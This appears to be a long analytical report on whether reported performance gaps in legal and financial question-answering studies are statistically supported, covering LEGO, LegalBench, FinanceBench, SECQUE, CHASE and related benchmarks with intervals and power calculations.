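With a fixed list of prompts, cross-validation takes almost no extra computation. The firm runs each prompt once on all 150 questions and calculates the scores for every round from those results. With an optimiser, it has to repeat the whole search in each round, without access to the group set aside. If someone has already read all 150 questions and written prompts to fix the failures, dividing the questions afterwards does not remove their influence on the prompts. The firm would need new questions,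 and a set of 64 would take about 256 attorney-hours at four hours each.

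## Legal question answering: which reported gaps hold up

Published legal comparisons often have enough questions to support their main conclusion, but their secondary claims depend on a few answers. Three studies give enough detail to tell which claims are well supported: one tests expert-built retrieval on Chinese exam questions, one tests search methods on US bar exam and housing questions, and one tests commercial legal research tools.

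### Expert-built retrieval on Chinese exam questions

*LEGO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that answers civil-law questions from China's National Judicial Examination by combining retrieval with a legal reasoning prompt. The system searches for articles of the Chinese Civil Code using a map that legal experts built over seven months, which links 409 short statements of legal rules to the articles that support them. The search adds articles one at a time and favours those that cover a rule the earlier ones missed. The system then prompts Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to state the governing rules and the relevant facts before judging each answer option.

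The test has 723 questions. A question can have several correct options, and an answer counts as correct only if it picks exactly those options, which keeps scores low. LEGO scored 40.5%. The table gives its lead over five of the 13 systems it was compared with, with paired bootstrap intervals. The p-values come from exact McNemar tests with a Holm correction for all 13 comparisons.

| LEGO compared with | Lead (points) | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
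|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, same model | 11.6 | 8.3 to 15.1 | below 0.001 |
| G-Retriever, same model | 8.9 | 5.4 to 12.3 | below 0.001 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, no retrieval | 3.6 | −0.4 to 7.5 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5, no retrieval | 3.0 | −1.1 to 7.1 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no retrieval | 0.6 | −3.5 to 4.6 | 0.84 |

LEGO's lead over other retrieval systems is far larger than chance would explain. Five of them use the same language model and search the same Civil Code as LEGO, and G-Retriever came closest. Chen and colleagues report that LEGO alone was right on 116 questions and G-Retriever alone on 52. Applying the paired formula to these discordant counts gives a standard error of 1.8 points and almost exactly the interval in the table.

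LEGO's lead over the three larger models could be due to chance. Against DeepSeek-V3, the lead is four questions, and detecting a true lead that small would take a test of nearly 80,000 questions. The leads could be due to chance even without the Holm correction, which multiplies the three largest p-values by only 3, 2 and 1. Uncorrected, they are about 0.09, 0.17 and 0.84. Chen and colleagues claim only that LEGO performs comparably to these models, and the intervals support that claim to within several points.

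An ablation study compared the full LEGO system with eleven versions that had parts replaced or removed, to find out which parts matter. Ten of the eleven differences were significant after a separate Holm correction. The table shows the four comparisons most relevant to the main question.

| Retrieval and prompt | Points below full LEGO | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, "think step by step" | 6.2 | 2.5 to 9.8 | 0.005 |
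| Expert retrieval, "think step by step" | 5.0 | 1.4 to 8.6 | 0.019 |
| Plain retrieval, LEGO's prompt | 4.7 | 1.5 to 7.9 | 0.019 |
| Expert retrieval, generic legal prompt | 3.2 | −0.1 to 6.5 | 0.067 |

The generic legal prompt uses IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), the format law students learn. It is the fairest comparison for LEGO's own prompt, and the difference between the two is not statistically significant in this sample. Here too the correction made no difference, because this comparison has the largest of the eleven p-values. If the true gain is 3.2 points, a test with 723 questions had only about a 50% chance of detecting it, and 80% power would require about 1,600 questions. The results therefore support LEGO's prompt over a plain instruction to reason step by step, but not over a good generic legal prompt.

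The two parts of LEGO also seem to work better together. Expert retrieval added 1.3 points with the step-by-step prompt and 4.7 with LEGO's prompt. The difference between those gains is 3.5 points, but its interval runs from −1.0 to 7.8, which includes zero, so Chen and colleagues make no formal claim about it. A difference between two gains is noisier than either gain, and this one would take about 2,300 questions to detect.

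These p-values don't account for one possible bias. Experts refined the eleven specific instructions in LEGO's prompt by studying the system's errors. If any of those errors came from the 723 test questions, the full system was tuned partly on the test set, which could inflate its score relative to that of the generic prompt, which wasn't tuned this way.

There is much less evidence that LEGO is especially strong on complex questions. Chen and colleagues sort questions by how many articles the official explanation cites. On those that cite four or more, LEGO scored 38.7% and the next-best systems scored 32.3%. The percentages imply 62 such questions, of which LEGO got 24 right and two other systems got 20 each. A four-question lead can never be significant under the exact test. The Wilson interval for LEGO's accuracy on this group runs from 28% to 51%, so it's also unclear whether its accuracy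 holds steady as questions get harder.

LEGO also scored highest on two sets of open-ended questions, which the statistical appendix does not cover. On 140 consultation questions, its average was 5.16 out of 10 and the next highest was 4.83. If the difference between the two scores on each question had a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, that lead would be right at the threshold of significance.

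### How much better search improves answers

LEGO's search finds far more of the relevant law than plain retrieval, but this alone hardly changed the answers. In the next table, Qwen3-8B answers directly, without a reasoning prompt. Recall is the share of articles cited in the official explanations that appear among the first eight search results.

| Articles given to the model | Recall | Accuracy |
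|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.5% |
| From plain retrieval | 28.0% | 28.9% |
| From embedding search over the Civil Code | 68.4% | 29.6% |
| From LEGO's search | 72.5% | 30.3% |
| The correct articles | 100% | 31.1% |

Replacing plain retrieval with LEGO's search raised recall by 45 points but accuracy by only 1.4 points, or ten questions. Ordinary embedding search over the Civil Code came within about four points of LEGO's recall, so the expert map accounts for little of the rise. Giving the model the correct articles raised accuracy by only 2.2 points over plain retrieval. Adding LEGO's prompt to those articles raised it by another ten points, which shows that the small model's main difficulty was applying the articles rather than finding them.

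Zheng and colleagues found a similar limit in US law when they tested search methods on 3,010 multiple-choice bar exam questions and the 6,853 yes/no questions of Housing Statute QA. Legal questions often share few words with the passages that answer them, so keyword search often misses those passages. They therefore had GPT-3.5 name the legal issue and list rules that might apply, then added this text to the search query, a technique called query expansion.

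With BM25 keyword search, expansion raised the share of questions with a relevant passage among the first ten results from 5.0% to 11.3% on the bar exam and from 40.8% to 51.1% on housing law. The 95% interval for each gain extends about one point either side, so both gains are too large to attribute to chance. The housing interval is somewhat too narrow because related yes/no items share statutes, but even a much wider interval around a 10-point gain could still exclude zero. The bar exam gain averages over two quite different sources, with a gain of 8.7 points on commercial practice questions and only 2.4 on questions from past exams.

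Zheng and colleagues use a simple calculation to explain why answers improved less than retrieval. The bar exam accuracy of Llama 3 8B, another small model, rose from 37.8% to 57.4% when it was given the correct passage, a gain of about 20 points. If search finds the correct passage for an extra 10% of questions, accuracy should rise by about 0.10 × 20 = 2 points.

If two methods disagree on 20% of questions, the sample-size formula gives a test size of about 3,900 questions for detecting a 2-point gain. It gives roughly 2,000 at 10% disagreement and 5,900 at 30%. The full Bar Exam QA dataset is near the middle of that range, but Zheng and colleagues released only 1,195 of its questions. At 20% disagreement, a comparison on those 1,195 questions has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 2-point gain, and a comparison on 150 questions has less than a one-in-ten chance.

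The published accuracies can be used to check the calculation. In the table, Llama is given only the first search result, so the predicted change in accuracy is the change in how often that result is a passage labelled relevant, multiplied by how much a correct passage raises accuracy.

| Questions and search method | Change in recall from expansion | Predicted change in accuracy | Measured change |
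|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, BM25 | +1.6 points | +0.3 | +3.7 |
| Bar exam, E5-large | +2.7 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Bar exam, E5-Mistral | −2.9 | −0.6 | +1.1 |
| Housing, BM25 | +4.0 | +0.7 | −0.8 |
| Housing, E5-large | +1.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Housing, E5-Mistral | +4.9 | +0.8 | −1.2 |

The prediction fails in both directions. The 3.7-point gain with BM25 is real, because its standard error would be only 1.3 points even if the two sets of answers were unrelated. The gain is also twelve times the predicted one. One likely reason is that courts restate the same rule in many opinions, so a passage can help without being the one the annotators labelled. GPT-3.5's analysis may matter more than the search, since Llama scored 42.7% when given that analysis instead of a passage and 42.8% with the BM25 result. (E5-large and E5-Mistral are embedding models.)

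On housing law, expansion improved recall but not accuracy. The small declines in accuracy in the table could be noise, particularly since results on related questions are correlated. Even so, they make a true gain of more than a point unlikely.

On the housing questions, having any search at all made a much larger difference. GPT-4o-mini answered 48.2% correctly with no passage and 71.7% with retrieved statutes, a gain of 23.5 points. About 65 independent questions would be enough to detect a gain that large, even if the two sets of answers were unrelated. But the starting point was unusually weak, since 48.2% is slightly worse than guessing on yes/no questions. Most of the gain also did not depend on finding the actual law, because GPT-4o-mini scored 68.5% when given GPT-3.5's analysis instead, only 3.2 points less than with the statutes. On the bar exam, retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's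 accuracy by only 0.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero even with 3,010 questions.

Better search sometimes produces clearly better answers. In *Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning*, Danielyan, Avetisyan and Davtyan (2026) compared their own embedding model with one from Google in an assistant for Uzbek law. Google's model placed a relevant provision in the top five results for 171 of 178 test queries, and theirs for 163. On a separate set of 504 questions, switching to Google's model raised the average answer score by 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, with each of three language models. They report no confidence intervals, but if the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.013 and all three gains are clear. The eight-query difference in retrieval is much less certain, so scoring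 the answers was the more sensitive test of the search step here.

### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

The gaps between commercial products can be much larger than those between search settings. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research tools and GPT-4 on 202 queries. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct and cited sources that supported it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of queries and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 42%. The products have changed since, so these scores don't describe the current versions, but 202 queries are enough to detect a gap of about 23 percentage points.

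If the results for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw were independent, the 23-point gap in accuracy would have a standard error of 4.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 32 points. Pairing the results by question would probably narrow that interval. The products also differ clearly in how often they hallucinate, meaning that an answer contains a false statement or a citation that does not support the claim. The rate was about 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for Westlaw, a difference of nearly four standard errors.

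Magesh and colleagues registered the queries publicly before running them, with one exception, and later made small wording changes to 15. Registration stops researchers from choosing queries after seeing which ones a product fails. But the queries aren't a random sample of lawyers' work, and some test known weaknesses, such as recently overruled cases, so the 65% doesn't estimate how often Lexis+ AI was right in daily use.

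Grading could also have affected the gap. A fourth grader re-marked 48 answers without seeing the original marks and agreed on 41, or 85.4%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.77 out of a possible 1. At 85.4% agreement, a second grader would mark about 59 of the two products' 404 answers differently. Closing the gap would take a net shift of about 46 answers in Westlaw's favour, so only strongly one-sided grading could explain it, not ordinary disagreement between graders.

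The scoring rule may explain part of the gap between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one false statement, and Westlaw's answers had more opportunities for error because they averaged 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219. The gap is real under this rule but might be smaller if each statement were scored separately.

Comparisons within the four categories of query are far weaker. The table assumes the same accuracies, 65% and 42%, in every category.

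| Queries | Number | Standard error of the gap, unpaired (points) | Detectable gap, unpaired | Detectable gap if scores correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202 | 4.8 | 14 | 11 |
| General research | 80 | 7.7 | 21 | 18 |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | 8.2 | 23 | 19 |
| Factual recall | 30 | 12.5 | 35 | 29 |
| False premise | 22 | 14.6 | 41 | 34 |

A gap as large as the overall one would be detectable in the two larger categories but would usually be missed in the two smaller ones. Even this estimate is optimistic, because some queries are closely related. Ten of the general research queries repeat ten others with an irrelevant passage added in front, and ten of the recall queries ask for a citation in the same strict format. A product that always leaves out the court's name could fail all ten citation queries for that reason alone.

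Magesh and colleagues found slightly higher hallucination rates on queries about a particular place or time than on general research queries. For a single product with a rate near 25%, the two categories would have to differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant. They also found the highest accuracy on false-premise queries, but part of that difference may come from more lenient marking, which counts "I cannot find any information on this topic" as correct.

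### Newer legal assistants

*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study of tenancy law, shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The researchers added safeguards one at a time to a research system that answers questions about renting in New South Wales. The safeguards include checks that sources apply to the tenant's situation and support each claim. The researchers kept related questions in the same split and fixed every setting before looking at the 300 test questions. Two legal experts graded the answers.

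| Measure | No safeguards | All safeguards | Change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 82.3% | 84.0% | +5 |
| Trustworthy responses | 58.7% | 82.3% | +71 |
| Serious failures | 20.7% | 5.7% | −45 |

A trustworthy response has to be legally correct, rest on suitable evidence and avoid serious failures such as an invented citation. The safeguards clearly changed both broader measures (p below 0.000001), but a gain of five correct answers could never be statistically significant. So 300 questions were plenty to detect the effect the safeguards were designed to have, but far too few to detect their effect on accuracy.

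By Liang and colleagues' definition, a trustworthy response should also be of the right kind: an answer, a request for more facts, a refusal or a referral. Yet one version of the system scored 78.0% on trustworthiness but chose the right kind of response only 69.0% of the time. The graders may have applied the definition less strictly than its wording suggests.

The test set is too small to support the breakdown by topic. Questions about access and privacy had the highest rate of serious failures, at 9.1%, and questions about the property's condition had the lowest, at 3.4%. If the test set has the same mix of topics as the full benchmark, those rates correspond to four failures in 44 questions and two in 59.

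The Uzbek study ranks methods on similarly small differences. Danielyan and colleagues trained an open embedding model on legal questions, and the number of queries for which it found a relevant provision in its top five results rose from 156 to 163 out of 178. This gain is statistically significant only if there were at most nine queries where one version succeeded and the other failed. An earlier version of the trained model succeeded on about 160 queries, so adding real user questions to the training data improved the result by about three queries.

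They chose Gemini 3 Flash to write the answers partly because it scored 0.850 on the 504 questions, against 0.839 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the standard error of about 0.013 assumed above, either model could be better. The choice is still reasonable, because Gemini cost less than a sixth as much and there is no evidence that it was much worse. The scores also depend on a language model grader, whose grades differed from those of human experts by an average of 1.29 points out of 10 on 52 questions.

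### One LegalBench task or many

LegalBench's tasks average 563 examples, but some are much smaller. One about price restrictions in contracts has 52 examples, and one about classifying trademarks has 100. If two models disagree on 20% of the questions, the minimum detectable gap is about 16.5 points with 50 questions and 12.1 points with 100. The benchmark often uses balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "yes" and "no" questions separately. If only ten of a task's 100 answers are "yes", this score is noisier than plain accuracy because each of those ten questions moves it by 5 points.

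A single task of this size can establish a large difference. In the hearsay task, Guha and colleagues tested whether 2023 models could identify hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its content is true. They report results for five types of question, which can be combined to get the totals.

| Type of question | Questions | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
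| Conduct that communicates nothing | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Statement made in court | 14 | 8 | 13 |
| Standard hearsay | 29 | 28 | 28 |
| Non-verbal communication | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Statement not offered to prove its truth | 20 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 94 | 64 | 78 |

GPT-4's lead of 14 questions, or 15 points, is significant. Given these totals, at most 34 questions can be discordant, and even in that least favourable case the exact test gives p = 0.02. No single type of question shows a significant difference, because the largest lead within a type is five questions. Guha and colleagues describe these groups as too small for rigorous statistical analysis.

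Averaging over many tasks can reveal much smaller differences than a single task can. GPT-4 averaged 75.2% on 118 tasks that involve interpreting legal texts, and GPT-3.5 averaged 72.6%. A single task with 100 questions would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting a true gap of 2.6 points. Guha and colleagues calculated the gap on each task and used a paired t-test to check whether the average gap differed from zero. They found p below 0.01.

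Here p is below 0.01 only if the standard deviation of the gaps across tasks is less than about 11 points. If it is close to 11, GPT-3.5 would score higher on roughly four tasks in ten. Some of this variation is noise from small test sets, and some is a real difference between kinds of work. A firm that reviews merger agreements therefore can't assume that the model that is better on average is also better at this work.

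The t-test also treats the tasks as independent, but 86 of the 118 come from three document collections, including 38 that each ask about a different type of clause in the same set of contracts. If gaps on tasks from the same collection had a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of the average gap would more than triple. The 2.6-point advantage would still describe these 118 tasks, but it might no longer be statistically significant as evidence about legal interpretation in general.

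The problem is more obvious for issue-spotting, where 16 of the 17 tasks come from posts on one legal advice forum. GPT-3.5 beat Claude 1 on 12 of those 16 tasks and lost on the 17th, which comes from another source. Guha and colleagues warn that the forum posts skew the average. Adding more tasks from the forum would make the comparison more precise for forum posts, but a claim about issue-spotting in general needs tasks from other sources.

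## Financial question answering: which reported gaps hold up

Research on financial question answering relies heavily on one small test set, the 150 public questions of FinanceBench. These are enough to show that getting the right document greatly affects a model's accuracy. But in many newer comparisons on the same questions, the methods differ by only a few answers.

### FinanceBench's 150 questions

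Islam and colleagues drew 50 questions from each of three types. Metrics-generated questions come from templates and ask for a figure in a financial statement or a ratio of such figures. Domain-relevant questions are generic analyst questions applied to a particular company. An annotator wrote each novel-generated question for one company and one filing. Templates produced 78% of the 10,231 questions in the full collection, compared with a third of the 150 sampled, so a score on the sample does not estimate accuracy on the full collection.

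A member of the research team labelled every answer as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer. The graders accepted tiny rounding errors and unit changes, but they marked a right answer as incorrect if its reasoning contradicted the evidence. The table gives eight of the 16 configurations. Where an answer was counted as neither correct nor incorrect, the model declined to answer.

| Model and documents supplied | Right | Accuracy | Wrong |
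|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, no documents | 14 | 9% | 5 |
| Llama 2, one search index for all filings | 29 | 19% | 104 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one search index for all filings | 29 | 19% | 20 |
| Llama 2, a separate index for each filing | 62 | 41% | 81 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, a separate index for each filing | 75 | 50% | 17 |
| Claude 2, whole filing in the prompt | 114 | 76% | 32 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, whole filing in the prompt | 118 | 79% | 26 |
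| GPT-4-Turbo, the correct page | 128 | 85% | 22 |

Islam and colleagues published the benchmark in November 2023. Their best-known result was that GPT-4-Turbo failed on 81% of the questions with retrieval from a single index shared by all the filings. With a separate index for each filing, the same model got 46 more questions right, a gap of 31 percentage points. The 95% interval for this gap runs from about 20 to 41 points even if the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated. The 150 questions are therefore enough to show that finding the right filing among some 360 was a large part of the difficulty. The model still failed on half of the questions when it searched only the right filing, so there were other difficulties too.

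The smaller gaps in the table are less certain. When both models were given the whole filing, GPT-4-Turbo answered four more questions correctly than Claude 2, a gap that can never be significant on the exact McNemar test. Giving GPT-4-Turbo the correct page instead of the whole filing added ten right answers. That gain is significant only if the two set-ups disagreed on at most 20 questions, and the totals are consistent with as many as 54 disagreements.

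Accuracy also does not show the clearest difference between Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo. With the shared index, each got 29 questions right, but Llama 2 gave 104 wrong answers and GPT-4-Turbo gave 20. An analyst who would rather get no answer than a wrong one has strong evidence for preferring GPT-4-Turbo here.

Putting the question before the filing instead of after it cut GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 79% to 25% and Claude 2's from 76% to 37%. When the prompt contained only the correct page, the same change raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy from 85% to 89%. This increase is only five or six questions, so it could easily be chance.

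### Why so many papers share them

Patronus AI, the company behind the benchmark, offers Islam and colleagues' 150 questions free for noncommercial use and sells licences for the rest, so retrieval papers from 2026 keep using the same sample. *AgenticRAG*, *Bad Genius* and the study of retrieval failures that splits its results by document type all use the full 150 questions and the same 84 filings.

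Scores from different papers are still hard to compare because the papers grade answers differently. Islam and colleagues graded by hand, *AgenticRAG* combined a language model grader with manual review, and *Bad Genius* graded with a language model that saw only the answer and the reference. Some papers also leave questions out. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) used only 141 of the 150 because the source documents for the other nine were broken or missing. A system that got 113 of those 141 right would score 80%, but its score on all 150 could be from 75% to 81%.

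### From 53% to 86% with the answer key

*Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (Xiong, Ghezavat and Hirpara, 2026) reports one of the largest gains on these questions. The paper's system searches the filings and has GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write an answer. A judge scores the answer for support in the evidence, completeness and correct figures. If the score is too low, the system retries up to twice, with more passages and a more careful prompt. It keeps the answer with the highest score.

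A single attempt answered 53% of the questions correctly (interval 45% to 61%), and the full system answered 86% correctly (interval 80% to 91%). Even without pairing, the 33-point gap has a standard error of only about 5 points, so chance in the choice of questions cannot explain it.

However, the judge had the reference answers in this test, so it could reject wrong answers until a right one appeared. No judge could do this for an analyst's new question, which has no answer key. Repeated attempts alone could therefore produce a large gain. If each attempt had an independent 53% chance of being right, at least one of three would be right 90% of the time. The true figure would be lower because attempts at the same question tend to fail together. A fair baseline would still give plain retrieval three attempts and the same answer key.

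Xiong and colleagues call this a critical limitation and also ran the system with a "blind" judge, which did not see the reference answers. The result was 31%, with an interval from 24% to 39%, but it is not clear what this number measures. They call it an acceptance rate in the text, which would mean the share of answers that satisfied the judge, but accuracy in the table of results. If it is accuracy, the full system scored well below the 53% of a single attempt. An acceptance rate of 31% would conflict with another table, in which the blind judge accepted 117 of the 150 first answers, or 78%.

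The number of retries gives a better idea of what the system could do in practice. The blind judge sent back 33 questions. Even if every retry had turned a wrong answer into a right one, accuracy would have risen by 22 points, less than the 33 points needed to get from 53% to 86%, so the 86% must depend on the answer key. By the paper's count, 12 of the 33 questions were corrected. If the system started from 53% and those corrections were genuine, it would have reached about 61%.

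The 36.4% correction rate in the abstract also comes from those 12 out of 33, which the paper describes as recovering "nearly 4 in 10" wrong answers. The Wilson interval for 12 out of 33 runs from 22% to 53%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one in five to about one in two. The rate also depends on the judge's scores. Low scores are partly due to chance, so some answers would score higher if they were graded again unchanged.

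### Ablations one to five questions apart

Xiong and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time and scored each version with the blind judge. They report the changes as percentages of the full system's score, which makes them look larger. A fall of "10.6%", for example, is 3.3 percentage points. Readers can use these relative changes to work out the number of questions behind each score.

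| Version | Score | Questions | Difference from the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 31% | 47 | – |
| Without more careful prompts on retries | 28% | 42 | −5 |
| Without wider search on retries | 30% | 45 | −2 |
| Without the automatic check of figures | 32% | 48 | +1 |
| One retry instead of two | 23% | 35 | −12 |

The first three differences are each five questions or fewer, and a gap that small is never significant, so they cannot be used to rank the components. Detecting a true gap of 3.3 points would take about 700 questions if the two versions disagreed on 10% of them, and 1,400 if they disagreed on 20%.

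The evidence for the second retry is stronger. Its 12-question gain is statistically significant if the two versions disagreed on at most 30 questions, which is plausible because they work the same way until the third attempt. But if the scores are acceptance rates, part of this gain is automatic, because the system lowers its passing threshold with each attempt.

Xiong and colleagues deserve credit for publishing intervals, which many papers on these questions omit. They also warn that 150 questions give the ablations little power, and they treat the one-question gain from removing the check of figures as possible noise. They are less careful with the five-question loss. They advise interpreting it cautiously in their limitations section, but still conclude that the more careful prompts contribute most.

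Their breakdown by question type lists single-attempt accuracy as 53% for all three types, but no whole number of right answers out of 50 gives 53%. The overall figure was probably copied into each row. The full system's scores of 82%, 96% and 80% do fit 50 questions per type (41, 48 and 40 right, for a total of 129). But without a separate baseline for each type, these scores don't support the paper's conclusion that retrying helps most on domain-relevant questions.

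### Five prompts on 565 questions

*SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test set, so we can learn more about prompts from it. Three financial analysts wrote its 565 questions about the filings of 29 companies. The model receives the relevant pages, so it doesn't have to search for them. GPT-4o grades each answer five times, and the combined grades determine whether the answer counts as fully correct.

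They tested seven models with five prompts. The baseline prompt asks the model to answer from the document. The others add step-by-step reasoning, reverse the order of the question and the document, or use a "financial" wording with stricter instructions, with or without step-by-step reasoning. They report no confidence intervals, but the scores and the number of questions are enough to calculate them. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a model's results with two prompts.

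| Model and change from the baseline prompt | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Interval, unpaired | Interval, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, opposite order | 69% to 68% | −1 | −6.4 to +4.4 | −4.8 to +2.8 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 69% to 67% | −2 | −7.4 to +3.4 | −5.8 to +1.8 |
| GPT-4o, financial wording | 69% to 62% | −7 | −12.5 to −1.5 | −10.9 to −3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, financial wording | 64% to 38% | −26 | −31.6 to −20.4 | −30.0 to −22.0 |

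For GPT-4o, the first three prompts are nearly tied. The baseline also had a small advantage because Ben Yoash and colleagues chose it as the configuration that did best overall on these same questions. If five prompts were equally good and any two disagreed on 20% of the questions, the highest-scoring one would score about 1.5 points above their average by chance.

GPT-4o-mini's 26-point drop in accuracy, or about 147 questions, is real. There are almost 20 questions per company on average, but even if this clustering tripled the variance, the unpaired interval would run from about 16 to 36 points. GPT-4o's 7-point drop with the same prompt is probably real too, although strong clustering could widen its interval enough to include zero.

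The cause of the fall is less certain because the financial prompt changes several things at once. It tells the model to answer concisely, use only the supplied text, not guess, and say so if it cannot answer. Answers averaged 152 tokens across the models, compared with 283 for the baseline. Refusals earn no credit, so part of the fall may come from the model declining more often, which some firms would prefer to wrong answers. But the instruction to decline cannot be the whole cause, because GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose to 56% when the prompt kept that instruction and added step-by-step reasoning.

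The order of question and document made little difference in SECQUE, but it changed accuracy by 39 to 54 points in FinanceBench's long prompts. Ben Yoash and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to newer models, but text length is at least as likely a reason. SECQUE's documents average about 5,400 tokens, while FinanceBench's long prompts held up to 100,000. Order also had no clear effect in FinanceBench when the prompt contained a single page.

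### CHASE and 45 sealed questions

Researchers can also use FinanceBench for tuning if they hold out some of its questions. *Bad Genius* presents CHASE, a method that improves an agent's harness, meaning the instructions, memory, search rules and tool rules around a fixed language model. One program edits the harness, while a second changes how the benchmark presents its material, but not the questions or evidence, to test whether the gains depend on quirks of the format.

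*Bad Genius* held back 45 of the 150 questions until every method had produced its final harness. The agent, using GPT-5.4, then answered each of these questions five times. The table compares the original harness with the versions produced by four tuning methods.

| Harness | Right answers out of 225 | Accuracy | Gain over the original (points) | Paired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 173 | 76.9% | – | – |
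| Meta-Harness | 151 | 67.1% | −9.8 | −16.9 to −2.7 |
| HarnessCompass | 175 | 77.8% | +0.9 | −4.4 to +6.2 |
| HarnessEvolve | 173 | 76.9% | 0.0 | −5.8 to +5.8 |
| CHASE | 176 | 78.2% | +1.3 | −4.9 to +7.6 |

CHASE has the highest score in the paper, but it leads the untuned harness by three answers out of 225 (45 questions with five runs each), or 1.3 points. The interval for this lead corresponds to a standard error of 3.2 points, so the minimum detectable gap is about 9 points. Confirming a true gain of 1.3 points would take about 2,000 questions with five runs each. The results on the 45 questions still make a true gain of more than about 8 points unlikely.

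The sealed questions also show that Meta-Harness made the agent about 10 points worse, a loss that remains significant after a correction for four comparisons. Meta-Harness had chosen the best of nine candidate harnesses on 30 other questions, where the winner scored 84.4% and the original 81.1%. Without the sealed questions, the paper would have reported an improvement of 3.3 points.

The tests of presentation quirks rest on even fewer questions. One test in the second round added a field to each search result stating a ten-line shift, but left the text unchanged. This reduced the edited harness's gain by 9.8 points on 15 questions. If those questions were as noisy as the final 45, the standard error would be about 5.5 points, so the effect could be chance. On the sealed questions, the same field had no clear effect on any method's gain, although HarnessCompass went from two answers ahead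 of the original to one behind.

*Bad Genius* took the harnesses that CHASE and HarnessEvolve had developed on another benchmark and ran them on FinanceBench without further tuning, so all 150 questions could be used for testing. This made the comparison about twice as precise. CHASE's harness scored 73.2%, the same as the original, and the interval for the difference ran from −3.3 to +3.1 points. This is reasonable evidence that any true difference is small.

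### What 928 analysts' tasks can separate

BigFinanceBench contains 928 open-ended research tasks, such as working out whether a company's adjusted profit is overstated if software development counts as a real cost. Wang and colleagues ran ten models three times on each task and had two language models grade every run. They report final-answer accuracy and a rubric score that gives credit for each correct step.

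Gemini 3.1 Pro led Gemini 3 Flash by 8.7 points on final answers. At accuracies near 40%, even an unpaired comparison of single runs would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so this gap is clear. On the rubric score, Flash led Pro by 2.3 points. That lead is significant if the per-task difference between their scores has a standard deviation below about 36 points, which is plausible but not certain.

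The top three models' rubric scores were within 0.3 points of each other. If the per-task differences had a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a true gap of 0.3 would take almost 80,000 tasks, far more than experts could write. Wang and colleagues treat the result as a tie and argue that the models are strong on different kinds of work, because each scored best on roughly a third of the tasks. But three identical models would also split the wins about equally by chance. A rule that picks a model by the type of task and source document beat the best single model by a relative 7.6%. This is better evidence of different strengths, provided the rule was scored on tasks that weren't used to set it.

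Only 50 of the tasks are public. Wang and colleagues found that these rank the ten models almost exactly as the full set does, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.956, so only one of the 45 pairs of models changed order. This is reassuring for models with widely spaced scores, but less so for comparing two similar pipelines, because the minimum detectable gap on 50 tasks is about 12 points with the same standard deviation of 30 points.

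The scores also depend on how the tasks were selected. An author could submit a question only if the team's own agent and at least one other leading system had failed on it. The best rubric score of 58.8% therefore reflects deliberately difficult questions, and the systems would probably score higher on an analyst's ordinary questions.

### When retrieval helps on exam questions

FinExam-10K is large enough to detect effects that would be too small to detect on FinanceBench. Lin and colleagues tested whether retrieving financial formulas helps a model answer questions from exam-preparation material. Retrieval on every question corrected hundreds of wrong answers but also made many right answers wrong, so the net effect was small or negative. Reporting only the total scores with and without retrieval would have made it look as if retrieval changed few answers.

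They then trained a gate, a small program that uses the question and the model's first answer to determine whether retrieval is worthwhile. They trained it on the 5,110 public questions and tested it on the 5,088 held-out ones. The gate triggered retrieval on 404 of the held-out questions, and overall accuracy rose from 70.83% to 71.23% (p = 0.0446).

Retrieval with the gate answers 20 more questions correctly. Under the exact McNemar test, the reported p-value is consistent with 55 wrong answers corrected and 35 right answers made wrong. Those counts give a paired interval of about 0.03 to 0.76 points, so retrieval with the gate probably helps, but by less than one point. The evidence for any gain is weak, since one fewer corrected answer would have raised the p-value to about 0.056.

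On 150 questions of the same kind, the gate would change whether the answer was right on only about three. No test could reach significance with so few changes, even if all three were corrections. The comparison is possible with 5,088 questions partly because the two versions rarely disagree. If two methods disagreed on 20% of the questions, the minimum detectable gap would be about 1.8 points even on this set.

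### What exam questions leave out

The more precise results come from a narrower task. An exam question provides the facts and three or four possible answers, so a random guess is right a quarter to a third of the time. An analyst usually has to find the right filing, choose between definitions of the same measure and decide which adjustments to make. Retrieval in Lin and colleagues' experiment means looking up formulas, so the result is weak evidence about whether a reranker would help with company filings.

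BigFinanceBench suggests that models differ most in finding figures and choosing definitions. In runs where a model got every figure and definition right, Wang and colleagues found that calculation scores differed by about 5 points between models, compared with about 50 points between easy and hard questions. An exam that supplies the facts may therefore miss much of the difference between a good financial research system and a poor one.

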